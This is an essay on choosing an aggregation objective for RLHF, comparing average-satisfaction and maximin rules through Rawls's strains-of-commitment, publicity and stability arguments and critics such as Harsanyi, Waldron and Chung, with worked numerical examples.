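# Strains of commitment, publicity and stability as tests of how AI training aggregates human preferences

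## The choice of an aggregation rule and Rawls's case against utilitarianism

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their behaviour from people's judgements of their answers. People disagree about how long an answer should be, for example, or whether a model should help with a risky request. Since a developer usually offers the same model to everybody, training has to combine these conflicting judgements into one target. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation objective. The two most widely defended rules are to choose the model with the highest average satisfaction across people, and to choose the model under which the worst-served group does best.

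Half a century ago, philosophers and economists debated the same pair of rules as rules for whole societies. Utilitarianism, in its modern form, holds that institutions should produce the highest average well-being. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) argued that the people who lose out under utilitarianism could not keep an agreement to it. He also argued that a principle of justice must be publicly known and that people living under it must come to support it. If those arguments hold for AI training, they count against using the average. Whether they hold depends on premises that Rawls set out for societies, some of which fit a chatbot better than others.

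### How raters' comparisons become a training target

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) outlines the standard method of training on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that can already write produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

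A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the choices to the scores. If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the chances. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

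The formula assumes that each answer has one true score and that raters who choose differently are making random errors. If a fifth of the raters consistently prefer the other answer, the reward model just gives the majority's answer a smaller lead. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write out what happens when the raters fall into groups. Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons and prefers the first answer with probability $p_u$. Training then fits the single reward model to the blend

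$$p = \sum_u \eta_u \, p_u,$$

so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data, which may be quite different from its share of the population.

Blending preferences also destroys information. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a small case with three possible answers. Half the people value them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. The middle answer is the obvious compromise, but once the developer drops the labels that show who chose what, every pair of answers is tied. The reward model cannot identify the compromise, and chance may select an answer that half the people value at 0. Zhong and colleagues conclude that pooling the data is already an implicit normative choice. The fitting procedure determines the aggregation rule without anyone choosing it.

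Written principles don't remove the problem. Some developers have a model compare answers using a list of principles, a method called constitutional AI. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, someone still has to decide whose views go into the list and how to combine them.

### Three objectives and an example

The alternative is to state a rule openly. Let $w_g$ be the share of people in group $g$, and let $V_g(m)$ be that group's satisfaction under model $m$, on a scale that allows comparison between groups. The average objective, which is the utilitarian rule, chooses the model that solves

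$$\max_m \sum_g w_g V_g(m).$$

The maximin objective looks only at the worst-served group:

$$\max_m \min_g V_g(m).$$

A compromise between them, the average with a floor, takes the highest average among the models that leave no group below a set minimum $f$:

$$\max_m \sum_g w_g V_g(m) \quad \text{subject to } V_g(m) \ge f \text{ for every } g.$$

In a hypothetical population, 80% of people belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a developer can release one of three models.

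| Model | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The average objective picks X, the maximin objective picks Z, and the average with a floor of 4 picks Y. These choices differ mainly because there are four members of A for every member of B. Going from Y to X takes 4 points from the one B member and gives the four A members 2 points each, a gain of 8 against a loss of 4. Going from Y to Z gives the B member 1 point and takes a total of 8 from the A members. The floor rule selects Y for any floor above 1 and up to 5. With a floor of 1 or lower it selects X, and with a floor above 6 no model qualifies.

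There are other candidates. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when a generative model should ask its user for clarification, uses a family of welfare rules with one parameter for aversion to inequality. At zero the rule is utilitarian, at infinity it is maximin, and at one it is Nash welfare, which multiplies people's satisfactions instead of adding them. On the figures above, Nash welfare would also choose Y.

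The formulas also depend on two further choices, the weights and the scale. Zhong and colleagues count every party equally and call this a normative choice. If A and B counted equally, whatever their size, the averages would be 5.5 for X, 6.5 for Y and 6 for Z, and the average objective would pick Y. The scale matters because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only gaps between scores, so raters in B would make the same comparisons if their satisfaction were 7, 11 and 12 instead of 1, 5 and 6. With the original weights, the average objective would still pick X, but maximin would switch from Z to Y, since A would become the worse-served group under both of those models. Comparisons between answers therefore cannot by themselves show which group is worst off, and applying maximin requires that judgement from another source. The average needs less information, but it still requires a unit that means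 the same for both groups.

Ordinary RLHF does not quite follow the average objective, so a case against utilitarianism is not necessarily a case against current practice. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that the usual reward model fails to recover average satisfaction when people's preferences differ, because it gives too little weight to strong preferences. In their example, 70% of people prefer one option by a single point, and 30% strongly prefer the other. Suppose the minority's preference is worth ten points. The first option then lowers average satisfaction by 2.3 points, but it still wins slightly more than half of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. Raising the minority's loss to a hundred points would barely change the share of comparisons it wins, because a rater can only choose the other answer, however much is at stake.

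*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. It considers how average welfare would change if a developer gave slightly more weight to one source of training data. If the weights were already the best possible by the utilitarian standard, giving any source slightly more weight would not raise average welfare. Ordinary RLHF guarantees only that the helpful and harmful changes cancel out on average. A minority with a great deal to lose can therefore fare worse under present methods than under the average utilitarianism that Rawls argued against.

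### The original position and the quarrel with Harsanyi

Rawls chooses between principles using the original position, a thought experiment in which people must agree on the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general facts of economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, religion or aims, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. The principles govern a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, its economy and the family, which Rawls calls the basic structure. These institutions shape people's whole lives, and people cannot easily leave them. The parties also know that they are choosing for a well-ordered society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives three conditions for such a society: everyone accepts the same principles and knows that the others do, the institutions satisfy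 those principles, and people comply out of a sense of justice.

Rawls thinks the parties would reject average utility and choose two principles instead. The first guarantees equal basic liberties and takes priority over the second, which requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only where they benefit the least advantaged. He calls this last requirement the difference principle. The maximin objective in AI training resembles the difference principle in form but in little else. It ranks models by satisfaction, whereas Rawls ranks institutions by people's shares of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, and it includes no basic liberties that take priority over it.

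The economist John Harsanyi had published his own version of the thought experiment in the 1950s. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he accepted the experiment but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a person who has no idea who she will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of $n$ people with well-being $u_1, \dots, u_n$, her expected well-being is the average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$, so a rational person chooses the society where the average is highest. Among the three models, she chooses X, which gives her an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 1. Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a rule for decisions. Someone in New York who could take a dull job there or an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse Chicago because the plane might crash, however small the risk. He thought maximin was no better as a rule of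 justice. If a doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, the difference principle gives the dose to the dying patient, who would gain only a few more months.

Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions and claimed only that the original position is an exception, for three reasons. First, the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, and he regarded the assumption of an equal chance of being anyone as a substitute for evidence they lack. Second, they can secure a satisfactory minimum by choosing his principles, and they care little about gaining more than that. Third, the other options include outcomes they could hardly accept, such as losing basic liberties for the sake of a greater total benefit. Rawls also objected that Harsanyi's chooser values each life by the aims of the person living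 it, rather than by her own aims as an ordinary gambler would, so the values she adds up do not come from any single point of view.

Decision theory alone probably can't settle this. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals. Rawls's set-up models autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's models impersonality, and the choice of ideal determines whether to allow probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* puts most weight on motivation, since Rawls specifies that his parties want primary goods and Harsanyi leaves their wants open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin is not a rational strategy even in the original position once the rival to Rawls's principles is average utility with guaranteed liberties, opportunities and a social minimum, because those guarantees remove the bad outcomes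 that justified the caution. For the three models, this means that the maximin reasoning, even if sound, might rule out X but gives no reason to prefer Z to Y if 4 is an adequate minimum.

### The arguments that do not depend on maximin

Section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* makes different arguments. The strains of commitment are the difficulty that people who fare worst under an agreement have in keeping it. Rawls holds that people cannot agree in good faith to a principle whose consequences they might be unable to bear. Publicity requires that people know the principles they live under and can know the reasons for them. Under utilitarianism, the losers would therefore know that they lost for the sake of others' gains. Psychological stability is the tendency of people to come to support a principle they know they live under, and Rawls expects less of it where support depends on strong sympathy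 with other people's interests. Finally, he argues that a society does more for its members' self-respect when it publicly arranges its inequalities for everyone's benefit.

These arguments are separate from the claim about rational choice under uncertainty. Rawls says they fit his maximin reasoning because they help to show how bad the bad outcomes are, but none of them needs the premise that probabilities are unknowable. A person could know that she has exactly one chance in five of landing in group B, and agree with Harsanyi that X is the best bet, but she might still be unable to keep the agreement after finding herself in B. The Chicago job offer is not relevant to this problem, because a traveller who risks her own life makes no promise to anyone about how she will behave if she loses.

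### Who the rule affects

In Rawls's society the same people choose the principles, live under them and bear the losses. AI training divides these roles among different groups. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the stakeholders, meaning everyone whom a system will affect, from the smaller group whom developers ask, often workers recruited through platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Upwork. The stakeholders include both users, who talk to the model, and third parties, who are affected when someone else uses it about them or on their behalf. Examples of third parties are a tenant whose landlord screens applications with a chatbot and a patient whose doctor drafts notes with one.

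The split changes what an aggregation rule can guarantee. Suppose B makes up a fifth of users but only a twentieth of raters. Pooled training gives B a twentieth of the weight, so a developer who reported the highest average among raters would be reporting the wrong average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences. Third parties have even less influence. The tenant supplies no comparisons, so her interests affect the reward model only if a rater happens to think of her.

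A rater also compares different things from Rawls's parties. They compare life prospects, meaning the rights, opportunities, income and conditions of self-respect that a person can expect over a whole life. A rater compares two answers to one prompt, which somebody else may have written. She often follows instructions about what to reward, such as helpfulness or the absence of bias, so her choice may not express her own taste. Even a sincere preference may concern other people. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, criticises economists for assuming that people care only about their own welfare, when many also have views about equity and how others should fare. A rater who prefers the more cautious of two medical answers may be thinking of a stranger. Her choice is evidence of what she thinks a good answer looks like, but only weak evidence of how well her own life will go under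 the finished model.

The numbers in the example are ambiguous in the same way. Group B's score of 1 under model X could mean that its members get recipes they don't care for, or that a model that employers, schools and clinics rely on serves them badly for years. Rawls was writing about the second kind of loss, and he expressly set aside the sacrifices people make for one another out of affection or in a short emergency. To use his arguments against X, one would first have to show that the 1 represents a large and lasting loss for the people in B.

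## The strains of commitment and which rule they support

The argument from the strains of commitment rests on the difference between a bet and an agreement. A gambler can place a bet intending to win her money back if she loses. Someone who enters an agreement has to accept the result, so she can agree in good faith only if she has reason to think she could accept losing. Rawls concludes that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose.

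### Five premises and a proviso

The argument in section 29 of *A Theory of Justice* needs five premises:

1. The agreement is final. The parties choose principles in perpetuity and get no second chance.
2. The principles govern life prospects, so a bad result affects a person's whole life.
3. A party may agree only to what she could honour in every foreseeable circumstance, including the one that is worst for her.
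4. Average utility may demand more than a person could honour, such as a lifelong loss of freedom so that others can have more.
5. At least one other principle carries no such risk.

If all five hold, the parties must reject average utility and choose a principle they could honour.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In Rawls's later account, people honour an agreement when they apply its principles willingly and affirm them in thought and conduct throughout their lives. Someone who complies only because she fears the police does not meet that standard. Premise 4 is partly a claim about psychology. The parties don't know their own temperaments, but Rawls believes they can tell from general knowledge of human motives which principle would put people under more stress.

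Under Rawls's proviso to premise 5, the parties would have to set the problem of strains aside if every available principle carried similar risks. A critic therefore has to show that utilitarianism could treat some people terribly and also name a rule that would treat nobody so badly.

Nobody made the agreement, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical contracts bind no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original position creates no new obligations but is a way to work out what people's existing convictions about justice commit them to. On that reading, the strains of commitment test whether one could justify a principle to the people who do worst under it, even if they never promised anything. Without that reading, the argument could hardly apply to AI training, since chatbot users do not negotiate the aggregation objective.

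Rawls gives no formula, but his test has a simple structure. Let $b$ be the lowest satisfaction that a person could live with while still honouring the agreement. Let $m_R(s)$ be the model that rule $R$ selects in circumstances $s$, where the circumstances include how large each group is and which models a developer could build. The rule passes the test if

$$\min_s \min_g V_g\big(m_R(s)\big) \ge b.$$

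The inner minimum picks out the worst-served group, and the outer one picks out the circumstances in which that group does worst, so the test covers every situation a rule might meet. The average objective fails if it would select an unbearable model for any realistic population, even if it would select a harmless one for another. Because the test is a threshold, raising the worst-served group far above $b$ does not improve a rule's result.

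### Applying the test to models X, Y and Z

In the running example, models X, Y and Z leave group B with a satisfaction of 1, 5 and 6 respectively, and group A never does worse than B. If people could live with any satisfaction of 4 or more, the average objective fails because it picks X. Y and Z both pass, and the argument gives no reason to choose between them.

A different threshold could change this. If people could bear nothing below 5.5, only Z would pass. If they could bear a 1, even X would pass, and the argument would not count against the average objective. If they needed at least 7, all three models would fail. Rawls's proviso might then apply, although he waives the problem only where the risks are similar, and a 1 may be much harder to bear than a 6. The strains can therefore favour Z over Y only if the limit of what people can bear lies between 5 and 6.

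The same reasoning applies to the rules that select Y and Z. Suppose a developer sets the floor at exactly $b$. Whenever some available model keeps every group at or above $b$, the maximin objective and the average with a floor will both choose such a model, so both rules pass the test. When no available model does, the floor rule selects nothing, but maximin still selects the least bad option. A developer who prefers the floor rule therefore needs a fallback for such cases, and maximin is an obvious candidate, though this is a much smaller role than Rawls wanted for the difference principle.

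### Waldron and the guaranteed minimum

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron presses this point against Rawls in *The strains of commitment* (2015), where he considers the case for maximin as a rule of rational choice precarious. At worst, it assumes that the parties are risk-averse, which begs the question. At best, it relies on doubts about whether a theory of rational betting designed for long series of bets can handle a single bet on one's whole life. The strains argument requires neither the assumption of risk aversion nor these doubts about betting theory.

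Its independence also limits what it can prove. In an earlier paper, Waldron asked what the parties would choose if the alternative to Rawls's principles were utilitarianism with a guaranteed social minimum. The minimum would remove the outcomes that people could not bear, and so the fear that made utilitarianism unacceptable. *Rawls and a social minimum*, Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, summarises his conclusion that finality and the strains of commitment would lead the parties to a minimum based on need. Rawls had not explained why avoiding the strains would require the higher minimum that the difference principle sets.

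The two minimums differ in kind as well as in level. Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* describes Waldron's as an absolute standard, based on what people need, and the difference principle as a relative one, based on how a society's classes compare with one another. For an AI model, an absolute standard might require that speakers of a minority language get medical answers accurate enough to act on. The developer could check this without knowing how well the model serves anyone else. To apply the maximin objective, the developer would have to compare satisfaction across all groups and then determine whether a different model could raise the lowest.

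Rawls accepted much of the criticism. He had suspected that anyone who tried to set a suitable minimum would unknowingly rely on the difference principle, and so would not be offering a real alternative to it. He later wrote that Waldron's idea of basic needs showed this to be a mistake, and he revised his argument. In his 1990 preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also said that he should have separated two comparisons. The first is between his two principles and average utility alone. In the second, both options include his guarantees of liberty and opportunity, and they differ only in whether the difference principle or average utility governs what remains. He thought the case for the difference principle in the second comparison was less evident, and unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for equal liberties.

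### Resentment and withdrawal

When Rawls worked out the second comparison in detail, he added a social minimum to the utilitarian side because he thought the parties would always insist on one. He called the result restricted utility, which maximises average utility subject to equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and a suitable minimum. The average with a floor is similar but doesn't guarantee the liberties or fair opportunity. Rawls conceded that his original argument is much weaker here, since both options protect people against the worst outcomes.

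Rawls replied by distinguishing two reactions to excessive strain. In the first, people become resentful, see themselves as oppressed and are ready to protest violently when they get the chance. In the second, they grow cynical and withdraw into their own social circles. They may never rebel, but they no longer regard the society's principles as their own. Rawls grants that a minimum covering basic needs would prevent the first reaction. He doubts that it would prevent the second, because people can have enough to live on and still feel that their society is not really theirs.

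The worry is easier to see when models improve. Suppose a new round of training lets a developer choose between a model that gives groups A and B satisfactions of 12 and 5 and another that gives them 9 and 8. The average with a floor, set at 4, picks the first. Group B has what it had under model Y, while A's satisfaction has risen by half. A satisfaction of 5 may still be bearable, but B's members might reasonably wonder whether the developer had them in mind. The maximin objective would pick the second model and raise their satisfaction by 3 points. A defender of the floor can answer that the floor should rise as models get better. Rawls similarly says that a minimum based on need would depend partly on a society's wealth, and he grants that the two kinds of minimum might be close in practice.

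His positive case for the difference principle in this comparison rests on reciprocity. He imagines people starting from equal shares and accepting inequalities as long as both the better-off and the worse-off gain from them. At some point, one group can gain only if the other loses, and the difference principle is an agreement to stop there. Model Z is at that point. Moving from Z to Y gives each member of A 2 points and takes 1 from each member of B, and moving on to X takes another 4 from each member of B. Reciprocity therefore favours Z over Y, even if a satisfaction of 5 is perfectly bearable.

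But reciprocity needs premises that the five-step argument did not. Rawls sees society as a system of cooperation between free and equal citizens, in which public institutions teach people to see themselves that way. He argues that the difference principle suits such a society, but admits that the balance of reasons is less decisive than in the first comparison. Users of a commercial chatbot are not obviously partners in such a system. Someone who gets a 5 and could have had a 6 has a weak claim that four other customers should each give up 2 points. Her claim would be stronger if a government used the model to run public services, because bad service would then be part of how her own state treated her.

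Withdrawal is hard to transfer for the same reason. Rawls means withdrawal from political life, and a person who loses interest in a chatbot may remain an engaged citizen. The part of his argument about unbearable outcomes therefore carries over most easily, and it supports a floor.

### What maximin asks of the better-off

Critics of maximin point out that it can also create strains. Under model Z, every member of group A gives up 4 points compared with X, and A has four times as many members as B. If B might be unable to honour an agreement to the average objective, A might also be unable to honour an agreement to maximin.

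Rawls expected some discontent of this kind. He concedes in section 29 that any principle may require large sacrifices from somebody, and that people who benefit from clearly unjust institutions may find it hard to accept reform. He adds that those people will know they could not have kept their position anyway. In his later work, he says that in a society governed by his principles, the better-off are the group most likely to want to renegotiate. Their power gives them the opportunity. Even so, Rawls thinks the difference principle requires less of them than utilitarianism requires of the poor. The better-off give up further gains from a position already the best in society, while the poor have to accept still less so that people above them can have more.

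This reply succeeds on the threshold version of the test. Maximin makes the worst-served group's level as high as the available models allow, and no other group falls below that level. If any available model would keep everyone at a bearable level, the model chosen under maximin will too, so A's level will be bearable. Members of A may dislike a 6 when they might have had a 10, but if B can live with a 6, they presumably can too.

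The reply is weaker if strain depends on what people give up as well as on what they end up with. Each group loses the following, compared with the model it likes best.

| Model | Loss to a member of A | Loss to a member of B | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 4 |

By this measure, X imposes the heaviest individual sacrifice, Z comes close behind and Y imposes the lightest. A's greater numbers do not affect the result, since the table compares one person with one person. Rawls would reject the measure because it treats the best outcome a group could have had as a baseline to which the group has some claim. He starts from equal shares, so on his view A has no claim to the 10. But anyone who thinks that disappointed expectations can also make an agreement hard to keep has a reason to prefer model Y, the compromise that the average with a floor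 can select.

### Unlikely disasters

Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin was that it lets the worst case settle a decision, however improbable that case is. Rawls replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) by distinguishing maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and he gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. In *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974), he treated risk aversion as a consequence of his argument rather than one of its assumptions.

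Still, a version of Harsanyi's complaint applies to the strains argument too. Rawls says that people cannot agree to a principle if there is a real possibility of an outcome they could not accept, and he doesn't say how small a chance has to be before it stops counting. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the dispute to a technical assumption called continuity. Take three outcomes, one good, one middling and one bad. Continuity holds that there is always some gamble between the good and the bad outcome that is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. With satisfactions of 10, 5 and 1, and a person who cares only about her expected satisfaction, the gamble has a chance $p$ of the 10 such that

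$$10p + 1(1-p) = 5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Model X gives an 80% chance of the 10, far more than four in nine, so this person prefers X to a certain 5. Someone who could never accept a 1 denies that any such $p$ exists short of certainty. Daskal regards this denial as the most natural Rawlsian answer to Harsanyi, but argues that it fails as a defence of the difference principle. The example suggests one reason, since refusing every gamble that includes a 1 rules out X but not Y or Z, neither of which includes a 1.

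Denying continuity also raises a difficulty. People accept tiny risks of death for small conveniences all the time, as Harsanyi's traveller to Chicago does. Even if a promise differs from a bet, a Rawlsian must still explain why a one-in-a-billion chance of an unbearable social position should be decisive. The difficulty is smaller in AI training. Behind the veil of ignorance, each person has only a chance of being in group B, but if a developer releases X, a fifth of the population is certain to be in that group, and the only uncertainty is which individuals.

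### Can the average objective supply its own floor?

A utilitarian can also reply to Rawls that if a position is unbearable, its score is too high. If B's satisfaction under X were −3 instead of 1, X and Y would have the same average, and if it were any lower, maximizing the average would mean choosing Y. A bad enough outcome outweighs the majority's gains, so no separate rule is necessary.

Rawls himself drew a curve of this shape when he discussed utilitarianism in his later work. It relates a person's share of primary goods to a measure of utility, which falls steeply below the level that his principles guarantee and rises only slowly above it. Hun Chung, a political scientist at Waseda University, used the curve in a 2020 article to argue that Rawls's case against utilitarianism defeats itself. In Chung's model, two groups share a fixed amount of wealth and differ in how much they need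 to make full use of their rights. Suppose there are 12 units to share, and the advantaged group needs 4 while the disadvantaged group needs 8. The difference principle depends only on the size of each share, so it gives both groups 6, which leaves the disadvantaged group 2 units short and the advantaged group with 2 more than it needs. With Rawls's curve, a utilitarian allocates 4 and 8, and both groups have enough. With 14 units, the utilitarian would split the extra 2 equally, allocating 5 and 9, whereas the difference principle would give each group 7 and still leave the disadvantaged group 1 unit short.

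Holt (2019), in *The Fundamental Interests of Citizens*, replies that Chung's utilitarian is really a Rawlsian. Rawls based the curve on what people need as free and equal citizens, while utilitarians add up people's actual preferences. Rawls had remarked that any conception of justice can be expressed as maximising a suitably adjusted utility function, so success with his curve does not support utilitarianism. Holt also notes that Rawls left room for differing needs when legislators apply the principles. Citizens would have equal access to health care, for example, without all receiving the same treatment. The reply is convincing about what the curve represents, but it is a weaker defence of the simple version of the difference principle in Chung's model, which still gives equal shares to people with unequal needs.

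This particular flaw would not affect the maximin objective in AI training, because that objective compares satisfaction instead of goods. Chung assumes that the two groups' curves have the same shape, but that the disadvantaged group's curve is shifted to the right by the extra wealth that group needs. An allocation of 4 and 8 therefore gives them equal satisfaction, and a maximin rule based on satisfaction would choose it too. The conflict in the model arises because its maximin rule compares goods.

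Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, raises a similar challenge. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Prospect Utilitarianism and the Original Position* combines utilitarianism with this psychology and concludes that Rawls's arguments on both sides become inconclusive at best. The strength of these arguments depends largely on which facts about human psychology the parties know. This is a weakness in premise 4, because Rawls appeals to general psychological knowledge without any measurement of how much people can bear.

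For a developer, though, the utilitarian answer works only if the data show how bad the terrible outcomes are. Ordinary comparisons between answers do this poorly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias showed that the usual reward model gives too little weight to strong preferences, so a loss that should count as −3 may look much milder. An explicit floor protects people even when the scores understate their losses, if the developer has other evidence that a group has fallen below it, such as tests of accuracy or interviews with the people affected. Even someone who accepts utilitarianism in principle therefore has a practical reason to add a floor.

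Setting the floor remains difficult. Rawls complained that the minimum in restricted utility is vague, and a developer has even less guidance than a legislature. If the floor is too low, training still in effect maximizes the average, and if it is too high, it may rule out every model. Maximin needs no floor, but it gives the worst-served group absolute priority, even when that group is already comfortable and a small gain for it would mean a large loss for everyone else. The strains of commitment cannot justify that priority, because comfortable people have no trouble keeping an agreement.

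### The conditions for an AI aggregation rule

The argument counts against the average objective in training only if three conditions hold. The first is that the choice must be final. Rawls's parties agree to a principle rather than a single policy, and the comparable choice in AI is the aggregation objective. A developer can retrain or replace a bad model within months, but if each new model comes from the same objective, and the groups and their preferences stay much the same, group B may lose every time. The condition fails if B can get the objective changed once the losses become clear.

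The second condition is that the stakes are high. Being left with a satisfaction of 1 must damage a person's prospects so badly that she could not willingly accept the rule that put her there. An irritating tone would not do this, but repeatedly getting unreliable help with a disability claim might, depending on how large the losses are and whether the same people keep bearing them.

The third condition is that the people who lose have no acceptable way out, and that the developer has another rule available that would spare them without placing a similar burden on somebody else. Rawls could assume the first part because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, human beings cannot opt out of belonging to some society. A chatbot user, however, may be able to switch to a competitor, and if switching is easy and the competitor serves her well, she has little to endure. The second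 part fails when one group could not live with a model that answers a certain kind of question and another could not live with one that refuses. Rawls's proviso would then apply, and the strains of commitment would give the developer no reason to prefer one aggregation objective to another, though they might give it a reason to offer more than one model.

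## Whether losses even out across prompts or fall on the same people

The average objective affects a regular chatbot user thousands of times, once for each prompt. She may get a worse answer than she wanted to one prompt and a better one to the next. If such losses are small and fall on everyone in turn, the average objective could leave every user well off, and nobody would have trouble keeping an agreement to use it. The economist Francis Edgeworth made a similar case for utilitarianism in the nineteenth century, and Rawls answered it in section 28 of *A Theory of Justice*.

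### Edgeworth's argument and Rawls's reply

Edgeworth wanted a standard that self-interested people would accept for judging taxes, property laws and other policies that markets cannot settle. As Rawls presents the argument, a government that always picks the policy with the greatest total benefit will sometimes hurt a particular citizen. But over many decisions she will probably do better under this standard than under any other, so she has a self-interested reason to accept it.

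Rawls replies that the argument depends on very unrealistic assumptions. The effects of the decisions must be more or less independent of one another, similar in size and fairly small. People must also move between social positions at random and live long enough for gains and losses to average out, unless some mechanism spreads the benefits evenly over time. In his counterexample, a country considers dropping its long-standing tariffs on imported food so that workers in new industries can eat more cheaply. The change may raise total welfare and still permanently weaken landowners' position. Landowners do not then become industrial workers, and later decisions need not make up for their losses.

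Rawls grants that the argument might give utility a subordinate place as a standard "for lesser questions of policy". That concession could cover much of what raters disagree about, such as the use of bullet points, which matters less than tariff policy.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts from each user, each answer either suits the user or doesn't, and a fifth of users lose on every prompt. If chance decides who they are each time, a user wins 800 times on average, with a standard deviation of

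$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 12.6.$$

Suppose a fifth of users lose on each of 1,000 prompts. If the losers are chosen at random each time, users win 800 times on average, about 95% of them win between 775 and 825 times, and fewer than one in ten thousand win fewer than 750. If the same fifth lose every time, the average is still 800, but four-fifths of users win on all 1,000 prompts and the rest win on none. The average objective ranks the two cases equally.

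Real disagreement probably lies in between. Suppose group B, a fifth of users, loses 40% of the time, and group A loses 15% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the average is still 800 wins, but each member of A wins about 850 times and each member of B about 600. More prompts would not help B, because the gap between the groups grows faster than the random variation within them. With 10,000 prompts, the random variation among B's members would grow from about 15 wins to about 49, while the gap between the groups would grow from 250 wins to 2,500.

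The size of each loss matters too. Suppose chance decides every loss, but one of the thousand prompts is about a benefits claim and counts for 1,000 points, while the others count for one point each. The standard deviation across users is then about 400, the same as when every prompt counts for one point and a fixed fifth of users lose on all of them. The fifth of users who get a bad answer about their claim cannot make up for it on the other 999 prompts, which are worth only 999 points in total.

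These figures assume that the model always gives the majority's answer. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ordinary RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each prompt and following her choice. A fixed minority of a fifth would then win about 200 prompts instead of none, the majority would win about 800 instead of 1,000, and the average per person would fall to 680. This holds only if the model chooses between answers with exactly the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. The minority's wins fall towards zero as reinforcement learning pushes the model harder towards the highest-scoring answer.

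### What a fixed rule does to a fixed minority

If friends vote by simple majority on where to eat, and most of them always want pizza, they will have pizza every time. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) uses this example to explain a remedy that Martin Lackner proposed in 2020. Each person's vote has a weight of $1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of times that person has already had their way. With four friends who want pizza and one who wants noodles, pizza wins the first three votes, the fourth is a tie, and in the long run noodles win about one vote in five. Edgeworth's argument depends on this kind of mechanism. Ordinary RLHF has no such mechanism, because the reward model scores every answer in the same way and keeps no record of who lost last time.

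Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study rules that a community chooses once and then uses repeatedly. Each person puts her own weights on the features of an option, such as the brevity and caution of a chatbot's answer. The usual way to combine people's views is to average these weights. If 80% of people have one set of weights and 20% have exactly the opposite set, the average is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times the majority's weights. The averaged weights therefore rank every pair of options as the majority would, so the minority never gets the option it prefers.

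Baharav and colleagues prove that a different kind of average, based on the angles between people's weights, can avoid this. If the options vary symmetrically in all directions, each group agrees with the resulting rankings at least as often as its share of the population. In the example, the compromise would lie 36 degrees from the majority's weights and 144 degrees from the minority's, so it would agree with the majority on 80% of pairs and with the minority on 20%. A fixed rule can therefore give a fixed minority its share. But the guarantee counts all pairs equally, so the minority's 20% could consist mostly of trivial ones.

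Chakraborty and colleagues had proved a related result about RLHF in 2024. They take the best possible model for one group and the model that RLHF produces from everyone's pooled comparisons, and call the difference between them, measured by that group's own preferences, the alignment gap. For a group $u$ whose preferences stand apart from everyone else's, their theorem has the form

$$\text{gap}_u \ge c\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u),$$

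where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences stand apart, and $c$ collects constants that describe the model and its training. A group with a tenth of the data has a final factor of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a group with half. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is less damaging to the average objective than the name suggests. It compares RLHF with a model tailored to one group, and no single model could match that standard for two groups that want different things, whatever the aggregation objective.

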